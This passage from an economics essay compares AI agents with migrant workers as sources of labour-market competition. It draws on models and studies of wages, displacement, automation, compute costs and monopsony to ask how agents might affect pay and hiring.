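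A single AI tool can complement one worker and substitute for another in the same occupation. Writing routine code is a simple task for a senior software engineer, who can hand it to AI and spend more time on design. For a junior engineer, writing that code is the expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson expect juniors' pay to fall, though the number of juniors might grow as people without deep technical skills enter the field.

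Althoff and Reichardt build this into their model as "simplification", in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. AI can also augment a task by making everyone faster at it, or automate it by doing it without a person. They had language models rate how far AI could simplify, augment or automate each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI could automate 22 percent of tasks.

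Average wages in that scenario rise by 28 percent, and the ratio between pay at the 90th and 10th percentiles falls by 24 percent. Most of the rise in wages comes from augmentation. Inequality falls because simplification lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be closed to them, and without it inequality would rise slightly. American job advertisements give some support to this part of the model. Since 2022, required expertise has fallen in the occupations the model predicts AI will simplify most, relative to other occupations.

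In Althoff and Reichardt's model, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Total pay rises most in construction and building maintenance, and falls in office administration and in business and finance. So the safer tasks are largely the ones that less educated natives left when migrants arrived. But predictions about particular skills are fragile. Mathematical skill gains value in the November 2025 version of the paper (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) but loses a little in the 2026 version.

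The gain in average wages also depends on the cost of adopting AI. Althoff and Reichardt inferred from surveys in 2024 that adoption costs about a quarter of a worker's output, and somewhat more for those who learn slowly. With these costs included, average wages rise by only 0.3 percent, though the pay ratio still falls by 15 percent. They expect the costs to fall as the technology matures.

The model may make the adjustment look easier than it is, for two reasons. It has no unemployment, so anyone whose job disappears moves directly into another. The simulated transition also treats AI's arrival as a single shock, so workers retrain once for a known set of tasks. If agents kept learning new tasks, some workers would have to retrain several times.

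### Displaced office workers by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the AI company Anthropic, adds unemployment. It divides American workers into a cognitive group (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff), which makes up 62 percent of employment, and everyone else. In its model, AI affects only cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs, increasingly in the other group.

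Such moves are uncommon. In American data from the 2010s, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found work did so in the other group. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. In the model, searching outside one's own group is normally 17 percent as effective as searching within it. Korinek and colleagues keep that figure in their modest scenario but lower it to 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that moving becomes harder when many people try it at once.

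The table gives their main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. GDP and pay are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
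| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI is a substitute for cognitive workers and a complement to everyone else. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so a richer economy cannot easily replace builders and cleaners with cheap cognitive work. Demand for builders and cleaners grows, and their pay rises even as displaced office workers join them.

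The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive pay understates the loss of demand for these workers, because the model assumes that their pay closes only half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. If pay adjusted immediately, it would fall by 42 percent and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent. If pay closed a tenth of the gap each year, it would end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. As with the Czech commuters in Germany, a study of pay alone could miss most of the harm.

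As in the one-sector model, the effect on pay also depends on how much the supply of capital responds to its rental price. In the extreme scenario, average pay rises by 9.7 percent if each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent, but falls by 9.2 percent if supply increases by only 1 percent.

Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They therefore assume that the jobs displaced workers move into are safe from automation. They also assume that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay, although real workers who change occupation often take a pay cut. These assumptions make moving look more rewarding than it may be.

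The scenarios are not forecasts, and the paper assigns them no probabilities. They diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities and use were growing. The speed of change matters as well as the number of jobs affected. One speaker in a Richmond Fed (2026) discussion said that fast changes are harder for economies to adjust to, and that retraining a factory worker as a lawyer might be harder than retraining a farm worker as a factory worker.

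### When agents take the work that trains people

Furman's first job at the Council of Economic Advisers, in the 1990s, was mostly writing short analyses, memos on economic data and draft reports. He believes AI could now do 95 percent of the job under the direction of senior economists. The other 5 percent was helping his boss on trips, which once included finding a new tie after a spill.

He attributes the difference between his first and last jobs to their tasks, and does not think seniority itself protects anyone. Some senior economists at the Council also spend their days on analysis and writing, which AI could do. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, are probably safer because they run meetings and build coalitions. A measure of exposure based on job titles or education could easily miss these differences in tasks.

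Furman also estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. The ten would do the tasks that AI can't, but the other 25 could not all move into those tasks, because the president needs a limited number of briefings. Natives could move into communication work when migrants arrived partly because demand for it grew. For people to escape competition from agents in the same way, demand for the tasks they keep has to grow too.

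Junior work also trains future seniors. Furman says he would not be the person he is today without that early experience and the mentoring that came with it. Natives who moved from manual work into supervision already knew the work they supervised. If agents do the simple tasks, beginners may never learn enough to do the expert ones.

Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $70,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $70,000, so training the analyst has no net cost. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the analyst's work is worth only $10,000, and training now costs the firm $60,000 a year. The firm recovers this only if the analyst stays, and a rival that trained nobody can afford to offer higher pay. Each firm would then prefer to hire people others have trained.

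A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper described in Fortune (2026) concludes that employers will eventually suffer too if enough entry-level jobs disappear. The article relates this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's idea that productivity grows as a by-product of experience. Althoff and Reichardt's model includes a similar loss. Workers learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current skill, so they learn less when AI makes tasks easier, and firms assign work without considering what it teaches. In the model, simplification makes many workers more productive at first but lowers average wages by about 3 percent on net.

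There are also reasons to expect firms and schools to adapt. In Entrepreneur, the MIT economist Frank Nagle calls cutting junior staff a "critical strategic mistake" because firms lose the people who would run them in a decade. He also argues that juniors benefit more from using AI. Autor and Thompson point out that doctors and pilots already learn through residencies and flight simulators, and expect similar arrangements to spread if AI removes the first steps of other careers. Some of these arrangements would require beginners to work unpaid or pay for their own training, which not everyone could afford.

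The evidence on whether AI helps beginners learn is mixed. Autor and Thompson cite a study in which an AI tool helped new customer-service workers reach mastery sooner, while Althoff and Reichardt cite an experiment in which using AI slowed the learning of new skills. Even a large drop in junior hiring would take years to produce a shortage of experienced staff. If an analyst needs ten years to become a senior, firms that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would face the full shortage around 2036, and only if AI agents still could not do a senior's work by then.

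## Whether employers use migrants and machines for the same work

Studies of American cities, Spanish provinces and German firms found that most of the adjustment to low-skilled migration took place within industries. Firms made similar products with more low-skilled workers, and one way to do that is to use fewer machines. If employers use fewer machines when migrants are plentiful and buy more when migrants leave, then migrants and machines do the same work, at least in those tasks.

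### Why plentiful labour discourages machines

Economists speak of endogenous technology adoption when firms choose their production methods according to which inputs are cheap. Dustmann and Schönberg add this choice to the one-sector model by dividing production into tasks, numbered from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex. On task x, a worker produces q(x) times as much as a machine, and q rises with complexity. A firm gives the task to a machine if that is cheaper:

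r < w / q(x)

Here r is the cost of renting the machine and w is the wage. Firms use machines for every task up to a cut-off and people for the rest. When migrants push wages down, people become cheaper than machines for tasks just below the cut-off, so firms give those tasks to people instead.

Suppose firms spend the same amount on every task, q(x) is 6x, and machines do the simplest third of tasks. The workforce then grows by 10 percent while the stock of machines stays the same. If firms cannot reassign tasks between workers and machines, wages fall by 3.1 percent, as in the one-sector model with fixed capital. If they can, the machines' share of tasks shrinks from 33.3 to 32.1 percent and wages fall by only 1.2 percent.

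### Factories that put off automation

Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, studied American plants that made equipment and fabricated metal products. In the 1980s and 1990s, immigration increased the supply of less-skilled workers much faster in some metropolitan areas than in others, partly because immigrants tend to settle near one another. Plants in the areas with faster growth adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output. Plants in faster- and slower-growth areas had started with similar plans to automate, so it is unlikely that immigrants had simply settled near plants that did not want to automate. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Immigration, skill mix, and the choice of technique*, used surveys of factory technology from 1988 and 1993 and found that some plants even gave up automation they already had.

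In a later review, *Immigration and Production Technology*, Lewis (2012) explains that the measure has to be machinery per unit of output, because an inflow of less-skilled workers would reduce machinery per worker even if machines were equally useful to all workers. A fall in machinery per unit of output suggests that machines were replacing less-skilled workers in particular. He estimates that a 10 percent rise in the ratio of high-school dropouts to high-school graduates lowered equipment per unit of output by about 1.7 percent.

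This response softens the effect on pay. Lewis simulates an economy in which machines replace less-skilled workers (with a σ of 2) but complement skilled ones. If the number of less-skilled workers grows by 10 percent relative to skilled workers, their relative pay falls by about 6 percent once firms have adjusted their machinery, compared with 10 percent if machines substituted equally well for both groups. The effect approaches zero as machines become closer to perfect substitutes for less-skilled workers. In the American data, relative wages still responded to the inflow, so the machines were imperfect substitutes.

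### Farms that lost their workers

At the end of 1964, the United States ended an agreement with Mexico that had supplied seasonal farm workers known as braceros. The government excluded almost half a million of them to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compares how farm labour markets changed in states that were more and less exposed to the loss.

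Clemens and colleagues could not detect any effect of the braceros' departure on farm wages or employment. Noisy data can produce such a result, but in the 2017 version of their paper they also reject the wage increase that theory predicts when technology stays the same. Farms had adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew. Dustmann and Schönberg cite a study by Shmuel San (2023), which found that American agricultural firms also directed their inventions towards saving labour after the braceros left.

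Machines can cancel the expected rise in pay when workers leave. Suppose a harvester costs $90,000 a year and does the work of three pickers, so no farm will pay a picker more than $30,000. Farms buy harvesters if pickers leave and keep fewer if pickers arrive, so migration doesn't change pickers' pay as long as farms use both. But if the annual cost of a harvester drops to $60,000, pickers' pay drops to $20,000, whether or not the country admits any migrants.

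Dustmann and Schönberg list similar cases from other countries. Swedish farms and factories used more capital after many workers had emigrated to the United States. When the United States tightened its immigration rules in the 1920s, fewer Italians left, and Italian firms became less likely to introduce labour-saving technology. Employers have therefore substituted machines for workers and workers for machines, though mostly in farming and manufacturing.

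### How many workers a robot replaces

In *From Immigrants to Robots*, Borjas and Freeman (2019) compared robots with immigrants by treating both as additions to an industry's labour supply. They combined records of robot shipments with census survey data on 19.5 million American workers between 2004 and 2016. Firms may buy robots because wages are high, so Borjas and Freeman predicted American purchases from shipments to the same industries in Japan and Germany. They used where immigrants had lived and worked in 1970 to predict later immigration.

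One more robot per 100 workers lowered natives' hourly pay in an industry by 1.2 percent, and a 1-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share lowered it by 0.4 percent. Each extra robot reduced the industry's employment by about 2.5 workers, while each extra immigrant displaced roughly 1.2 existing workers, though that last estimate is imprecise. Borjas and Freeman conclude that a robot has about the same effect as two to three workers. These estimates are changes relative to other industries, so they don't measure what happened to displaced workers who found jobs elsewhere.

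Robots raised the pay of college graduates, whereas immigrants lowered it. Robots and immigrants were also mostly in different industries, as these figures for 2016 show.

| Industry | Robots per 100 workers | Immigrant share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 15.9 | 26% |
| Cars | 12.3 | 11% |
| Rubber and plastics | 3.2 | 15% |
| Food and drink | 0.8 | 26% |
| Construction | 0.0 | 24% |
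| Farming, forestry and fishing | 0.0 | 30% |
| Textiles | 0.0 | 35% |

The count covers only programmable industrial robots, so it excludes harvesters and automatic looms. Still, a robot could not have taken over the work an immigrant did on a building site in 2016.

### When robots and migrants arrive together

Robots and migrants can harm the same workers even if no employer chooses between them. *Intersecting Shocks* (Bennett and Johnsen, 2025) studies Norway, where robots spread through manufacturing while workers from countries that joined the European Union in 2004 moved into construction. Some construction trades require Norwegian licences that are slow and costly for foreigners to obtain. By 2017, these migrants made up 22 percent of workers in the unlicensed trades but 7 percent in the licensed ones.

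Bennett and Johnsen followed about 92,000 men who worked in construction in 2000 and measured how their earnings had changed by 2015. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1996 and how many robots those industries adopted in five other European countries. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, construction workers' earnings fell by 2.9 percent, almost as much as manufacturing workers' earnings, although construction used hardly any robots. The construction workers who lost earnings were those whose skills suited factory work. Displaced factory workers probably competed with them for building jobs, and the construction workers could no longer count on finding factory jobs themselves.

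In licensed trades, one additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered earnings by 1 percent. In unlicensed trades, which were open to migrants, it lowered them by a further 2.8 percent. This further loss is the interaction between robots and migration. In areas with no new robots, earnings grew 2.2 percentage points less in unlicensed trades than in licensed ones between 2000 and 2015. The separate effects of robots and migration therefore add up to a loss of 3.2 percent, but the loss from both together was 6 percent. Only the interaction is statistically significant, and the separate effects are too imprecise to show that either robots or migration is harmless alone.

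Workers who faced both shocks mostly kept working but in worse jobs. They were more likely to move into services such as shop work, and they moved to lower-paying employers. These changes account for about half of the interaction effect.

The Norwegian result does not show that firms swapped migrants for robots. Bennett and Johnsen found no link between an area's exposure to robots and its inflow of migrants. But they predicted exposure from robot use abroad, so a Norwegian firm that put off buying a robot because it could hire Polish workers would not have affected the measure.

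The pattern may also depend on how easily migrants move. In American data, Chopra and Mukherji found that immigrants' choices of where to live reduced the wage losses that robots caused for low-skilled natives. The estimated effect is small: wages fell by 0.07 percentage points less in an area with a typical share of low-skilled immigrants than in one at the 25th percentile.

### Migrants who complement technology

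Migrants can also do the work that new technology leaves over or creates. *Computerization and Immigration* finds that computers attracted immigrants to the United States and that these immigrants increasingly specialised in manual services. In *Offshoring, Automation, Low-Skilled Immigration, and Labor Market Polarization* (2022), Federico Mandelman and Andrei Zlate explain that automation could not take over such jobs, which have to be done by hand and on site. They find that immigration accounts for the growth in low-skilled employment and held down pay in those jobs. The same technological change could therefore replace immigrants in factories and increase demand for them as cleaners.

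Skilled migrants help to build AI. Hanson (2021), in *Immigration and Regional Specialization in AI*, identified AI-related occupations from job titles that combine words such as "software" or "data" with words such as "scientist" or "designer". Foreign-born workers accounted for 55 percent of the growth in hours worked in these occupations between 2000 and 2018. Hanson used earlier immigrants' settlement patterns to predict the inflow of college-educated immigrants into each American commuting zone. Zones with larger predicted inflows became more specialised in AI-related work. Foreign-born workers accounted for the whole increase, and there was no clear effect on how many natives did such work.

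Hanson concludes that a shortage of highly skilled people may limit the growth of AI-related jobs, and that immigration can ease the shortage. His categories include ordinary information-technology jobs and cover people who create AI, not people who use it. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled migrants contribute to the supply of AI, but it provides little evidence on whether AI raises their pay. An engineer who designs harvesters complements the harvester industry, while a picker competes with the harvesters. A programmer who helps build coding agents could both complement the AI industry and compete with its products. Hanson's data end in 2018, before AI agents could do much of a programmer's job.

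### Whether AI removes the need for immigration

Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told a panel in Davos on 20 January 2026 that AI would displace so many jobs that mass immigration would become unnecessary. According to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026), he expected plenty of jobs for a country's own citizens, "especially those with vocational training". He made an exception for migrants with a very specialised skill.

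Rufo's version of this idea depends on AI doing migrants' jobs, whereas Karp's seems to depend on citizens taking those jobs after losing other work to AI. But office workers seldom move into other kinds of job, and in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in those other jobs rises steeply even though displaced office workers compete for them. That rise would give employers more reason to recruit builders and carers from abroad, at least until robots could do that work.

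AI agents compete most directly with migrants who work at a desk, such as programmers on H-1B visas. Karp would still admit some of these people for their specialised skills. Low-skilled migrants mostly do physical work, which an agent cannot do without a robot.

The bracero study gives Karp's conclusion some support, since American farms managed without half a million migrant workers. But they needed suitable machines or different crops to do so, and American farm workers did not detectably gain. The Norwegian study supports a different argument for limiting immigration, that displaced workers lose more when migrants enter the trades those workers would otherwise turn to. This is a reason to worry about when migrants arrive, but it doesn't imply that employers will stop wanting them.

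### From harvesters to office agents

As with other technologies, a firm should have less reason to give a task to an AI agent where people who can do it are plentiful and cheap. But the machines that Lewis studied replaced the least-skilled workers, while agents mainly do work that employers have given to graduates. An inflow of foreign graduates should therefore slow the adoption of agents, while an inflow of farm workers should make little difference.

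Earlier office technology seems to have followed the opposite pattern. Mark Doms and Lewis found that American cities where immigration raised the share of graduates adopted more computers per worker in the 1990s. Lewis warns that this could have happened even if computers were equally useful to all workers. Still, a firm with many graduates had good reason to buy computers for them, and it may have less reason to rent agents that do their jobs. The H-1B visa lotteries could test whether agents and skilled migrants do the same work. If they do, firms that lose the lottery should rent more agents than firms that win.

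Two of the findings on farm and factory machines are hard to apply to AI agents. Borjas and Freeman had no data on office software, and their figure of two to three workers per robot has no clear equivalent for agents, because a firm can run one copy of an agent or a thousand. The speed of the response may also differ. A farm that has already paid for a harvester will usually keep using it even if pickers become cheaper, whereas a firm that rents an agent by the hour can stop as soon as people cost less, provided it can still find people who know how to do the work.

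## What AI agents cost and how cheap newcomers change hiring

Conditions in migrants' home countries and border controls limit how many migrants a country receives, however high its wages. The number of AI agents depends on what firms will pay and on the supply of chips and electricity.

In the short run, chips are the tighter limit. *Economic impact of AI*, a summary page from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. If it also worked at a person's pace, even 33 million agents would equal roughly 140 million workers.

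Manufacturers cannot quickly raise that number. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of the fast memory these chips need, and a similar share of the capacity for packaging chips and memory together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while use has recently grown about tenfold. The demand figures are rough, but if the gap persists, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

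The cost of any given AI ability falls fast over several years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. A September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much recent progress has come from models that cost more to run. An employer may therefore pay very little for work that agents could already do well last year, but a lot for work they have only just become able to do.

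### Barnett's model of unlimited workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a huge addition to the workforce. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. In the one-sector model, such systems are perfect substitutes for people, so they lower wages unless capital or productivity grows enough to compensate. Barnett thinks AGI could multiply faster than other capital. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and many permits.

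With capital's share of income at one third, wages would fall by 90 percent if the workforce, human and artificial, grew a thousandfold while other capital stayed the same. Barnett acknowledges that AGI would also help build factories and speed up research, and he finds it plausible that wages will stay steady or rise for many years.

Barnett's long-run argument relies on land and energy, which investment cannot expand. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same amount of land, wages fall by half. A doubling of productivity would cancel that loss, but he argues that productivity cannot keep growing forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

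When people are the only workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of survival, because the population would shrink until they recovered. In Barnett's model the lower limit is instead the cost of an AGI's energy, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year guess depends mostly on factories and other equipment falling far behind the number of AGIs. Land can hardly account for it, since a thousandfold expansion only halves wages in the example. Wages are also only one source of income, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect in *Life after work* (2025) that most people will be much better off even if pay collapses.

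### Whether agents are perfect substitutes

Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) objects that the argument depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution. Under that assumption, agents replace people at the same rate in every task, so an agent that does the work of ten programmers must also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even graduates and non-graduates aren't perfect substitutes, and economists often put the elasticity of substitution between them at about 2. Agents and people may not be perfect substitutes either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

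The essay's title refers to a popular comparison between workers and the horses that tractors replaced. Unlike those horses, which had little else to do, workers can move to producing whatever customers buy with the money they save. When power looms reduced the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, cloth became so cheap that textile employment rose for decades before it fell. Human work would lose all its value only if no product needed any of it, including design, delivery and maintenance.

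Economic Forces also calculates what share of income workers might keep if AI takes over 85 percent of the economy. If the other 15 percent of spending goes to things such as elder care and live performance, and labour receives at least 30 percent of that spending, workers would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all income. The 4.5 percent is a minimum only if both the 15 and 30 percent figures are right. Workers now receive two thirds of income, so at a 4.5 percent share, the economy would have to grow to about 15 times its current size to keep their total pay the same.

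American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67 percent of their value added, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. This is weaker evidence about AI agents than it looks, because most of that software was a tool for its users and could not do their jobs.

Imperfect substitution also doesn't help people much if agents are cheaper in every task. An agent that replaces a thousand programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute for people in general. An employer that can rent as many agents as it wants at a low price will still use them for both kinds of work.

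### The most an employer will pay a person

Some commentators reason that agents cost almost nothing to copy, so the wage for any work they can do must fall to zero. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, rejects this because each copy needs compute to run. In Zhu's account, an agent is a way of turning capital into labour services, and its cost puts a ceiling on human pay for the same work:

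W ≤ λ · k · r

W is the hourly wage, r is the hourly rent of an AI chip, k is the number of chip-hours that an hour of agent work uses, and λ is the number of agent hours needed to match one hour of a person's work.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and an agent running on one chip does the same work as a person in the same time. The agent then does an hour of the person's work for $2. If the person asks for $10 an hour, the firm saves $8 an hour by renting the agent. If the firm pays the $10 anyway, a rival that rents agents can undercut its prices. People must therefore accept $2 an hour or leave that kind of work. If they accept less, no firm rents agents. Where people and agents do the work side by side, both cost exactly $2 an hour.

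As with farm pickers and harvesters, the number of people who want the job does not affect this limit, because when workers are scarce, firms rent more agents instead of raising pay.

Zhu's illustrative ceilings, based on prices from 2024 and 2025, range from 5 cents an hour for simple tasks that a small model does better than a person to $10 an hour for harder tasks at which a person is twice as productive as the agent. Zhu bases the range for λ on studies of people using AI assistants, which do not show how much an agent achieves alone. Heavy users can also spend much more than $2 an hour. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, or $37.50 an hour over an eight-hour day, though that may pay for several agents at once.

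The cost of an agent also includes checking its work. If a supervisor who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each hour of an agent's output, the cost rises from $2 to $12 an hour. If the supervisor has to throw away a quarter of the output, each usable hour costs $16. A person who needs no checking could earn up to $16 an hour for the same work. Better models would lower this limit even if chip prices stayed the same.

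When agents are imperfect substitutes for people, wages have no fixed ceiling. In a CES function that gives people and agents equal weight, the ratio of a person's wage to an agent's cost is the number of agent hours per human hour, raised to the power 1/σ. With 100 agent hours for each human hour and agents at $2 an hour, a person earns $20 an hour if σ is 2 but only about $5 if σ is 5. Zhu expects the ceiling to matter most in jobs made up of replaceable tasks. A junior paralegal who spends 80 percent of the day extracting clauses and comparing contracts with templates is more exposed than a senior litigator who spends 30 percent on such work.

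Under this formula, a tax on compute would raise the wage ceiling, while public subsidies for compute or cheap electricity for data centres would lower it. Policies that make AI cheaper for customers would therefore also reduce the most that people competing with it can earn.

### Why new capital may not restore wages

After an inflow of migrants, new capital can bring wages back to their old level because the number of migrants doesn't grow with it. But firms can add agents whenever extra capital makes labour more valuable. In the following example, an economy has 100 workers who earn $20 an hour, capital receives a third of income, and agents that are perfect substitutes for people become available at $10 an hour.

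| Situation | Capital | Agents | Hourly wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | 0 | $20.00 | 1.0 times the old level |
| Agents arrive and capital stays fixed | 100 | 700 | $10.00 | 4.0 times |
| Capital doubles and the number of agents stays the same | 200 | 700 | $12.60 | 2.5 times |
| Firms rent more agents | 200 | 1,500 | $10.00 | 4.0 times |

In the third row, wages have begun to recover, as they would after migration. But firms then earn $12.60 from an agent that costs $10, so they rent 800 more, and the wage falls back to $10. Investors still earn four times the old return, so they have a strong incentive to add more capital, which brings in more agents.

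This expansion cannot continue forever, because something that firms need will run short. If compute runs short first, agents become more expensive and human pay rises with their price. If factories or land run short first, agents stay cheap and human pay stays low. A shortage of something that agents need and people do not therefore protects workers, while a shortage of something that both need, such as buildings, can leave workers poorer.

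In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) follows this process to its end in an economy where compute keeps growing and can do every kind of work. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Energy production and logistics may be bottlenecks, and hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A person's pay approaches the value of the compute needed to do their most demanding task. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

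Pay therefore stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero as compute becomes more abundant. How soon this happens depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one brain. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion people, which would take 7 to 13 years if it grew 3.4-fold a year. Operations per second are a crude measure of useful work, so this gives only a sense of scale.

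Restrepo also proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so they would not accept less outside it. This result seems to contradict both Barnett and the $2 ceiling.

The results are consistent once wages are measured by what they buy. Suppose a product takes only an hour of work to make. When agents cut the cost of that hour from $20 to $2, the product's price also falls from $20 to $2, so an hour's pay still buys one unit. If the product also needs $10 of building space, its price falls only from $30 to $12. An hour's pay used to buy two thirds of a unit and now buys a sixth. The zone without AI fails for the same reason, because its residents would have to outbid AI companies for land and buildings. Restrepo accepts that the proof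 no longer holds when production needs other finite resources. Even then, the combined income from wages and those resources would rise, but workers would share in the increase only if they owned some of the resources.

Wages could fall gradually or suddenly as firms automate more tasks. Restrepo finds that when compute is the main constraint, firms automate each task slowly and workers have time to move. When the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms already have spare compute and adopt a new method at once. Workers may earn a growing premium for the one task that AI cannot do, then lose it as soon as AI can do that task. The shortage of chips in 2026 suggests the gradual path, but a new model can still make a task automatable suddenly.

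Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens if compute becomes so plentiful that some of it goes unused. Well-defined problems for AI to work on may then be scarce. Turning a vague need into such a problem costs money because somebody has to specify the job, supply the data and verify the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and an AI working alone solves 80 percent of those it attempts, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a problem costs $50, firms prepare more until they have used all the compute, which then rents for $30 per attempt. People can then earn money by saving compute. If preparation costs $90, firms stop creating problems and the price of compute falls to zero. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, but those who can solve the remaining 20 percent of problems stay employed.

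If every problem still needs a person at some stage, for example to accept legal responsibility, human time is the bottleneck. All the income then goes to workers, and their pay becomes more equal because free AI makes up for much of the difference in what they know. Garicano's example is radiology. Some AI systems had beaten radiologists on tests by 2017, but demand for radiologists and their pay later reached record highs.

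### Migrants who accept less pay

In the models so far, competition forces employers to pay workers what they add to output. Some migration economists drop that assumption and model a monopsonistic labour market, where each employer can pay less without losing all its staff because changing jobs is hard or people like where they work. Dustmann and Schönberg show that if migrants and natives are equally willing to change jobs, immigration affects wages as it does in the one-sector model. Wages fall at first, then higher profits attract new firms until wages recover. The results change if migrants will work for less than natives, perhaps because a visa ties them to one employer or because they would find unemployment harder to bear.

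Michael Amior and Alan Manning (2024) study employers with more power over migrants than over natives. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracts β percent more workers to a firm, the most profitable wage is β/(β+1) of what a worker adds to output. Suppose each worker adds $20 an hour, and β is 4 for natives and 1 for migrants. The most profitable wages are then $16 for natives and $10 for migrants. If the firm has to pay everyone the same, it pays $16 when all its workers are natives, $15.45 when a fifth are migrants, and $14.29 when half are, so natives earn less even though they still add $20 an hour.

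Amior and Jan Stuhler (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a search model, in which workers take time to find jobs and firms take time to fill them. Each firm advertises a single wage, either a high one that attracts everyone or a low one that only migrants accept. As more migrants arrive, more firms choose the low wage. Natives turn those jobs down, so native employment can fall by more than one job for each migrant. Amior and Stuhler found support for the model in two waves of migration to Germany, where native wages and employment fell more in low-productivity firms, which employed many migrants.

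Andri Chassamboulli and Theodore Palivos (2013, 2014) also use a search model with cheap migrant labour, but in their model natives may gain. Firms bargain with each worker separately. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour, and a native could get the equivalent of $20 elsewhere but a migrant only $10. If the worker gets that amount and splits the rest of the $40 equally with the firm, a native earns $30 and a migrant $25, so the firm makes $10 from a native and $15 from a migrant. A firm that creates a post does not know who will fill it, so the more migrants there are, the more profit it expects and the more posts it creates. Natives then find jobs faster and can negotiate more than $30.

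The models give different results because their assumptions differ in two ways. Amior and Manning, like Amior and Stuhler, assume that firms offer everyone the same wage, and they leave out the jobs that higher profits might create. Chassamboulli and Palivos let wages differ and assume that migrants and natives do not compete for the same jobs. Dustmann and Schönberg consider it unclear which assumptions are more realistic, partly because economists have little evidence on how immigration affects firm creation.

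### Agents have a price but no reservation wage

A reservation wage is the lowest pay for which someone will take a job. An agent has none, but its provider will not run it for less than it costs. Firms have no reason to pay an agent the same as a person, so the assumption of separate pay fits agents better than the assumption of a single wage. Separate pay also removes the loss that Amior and Manning describe, because a firm doesn't have to cut the wage it offers people to benefit from cheap agents.

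The gain that Chassamboulli and Palivos describe is much less certain. Natives gain in their model because firms create posts in the hope of hiring a cheap migrant and then sometimes hire a native instead. A firm can rent an AI agent without creating a post that a person might fill. Christoph Albert's 2021 model is closer to this case because its firms may receive several applications and choose among them, so cheap newcomers lead firms to create more jobs but also compete for those jobs.

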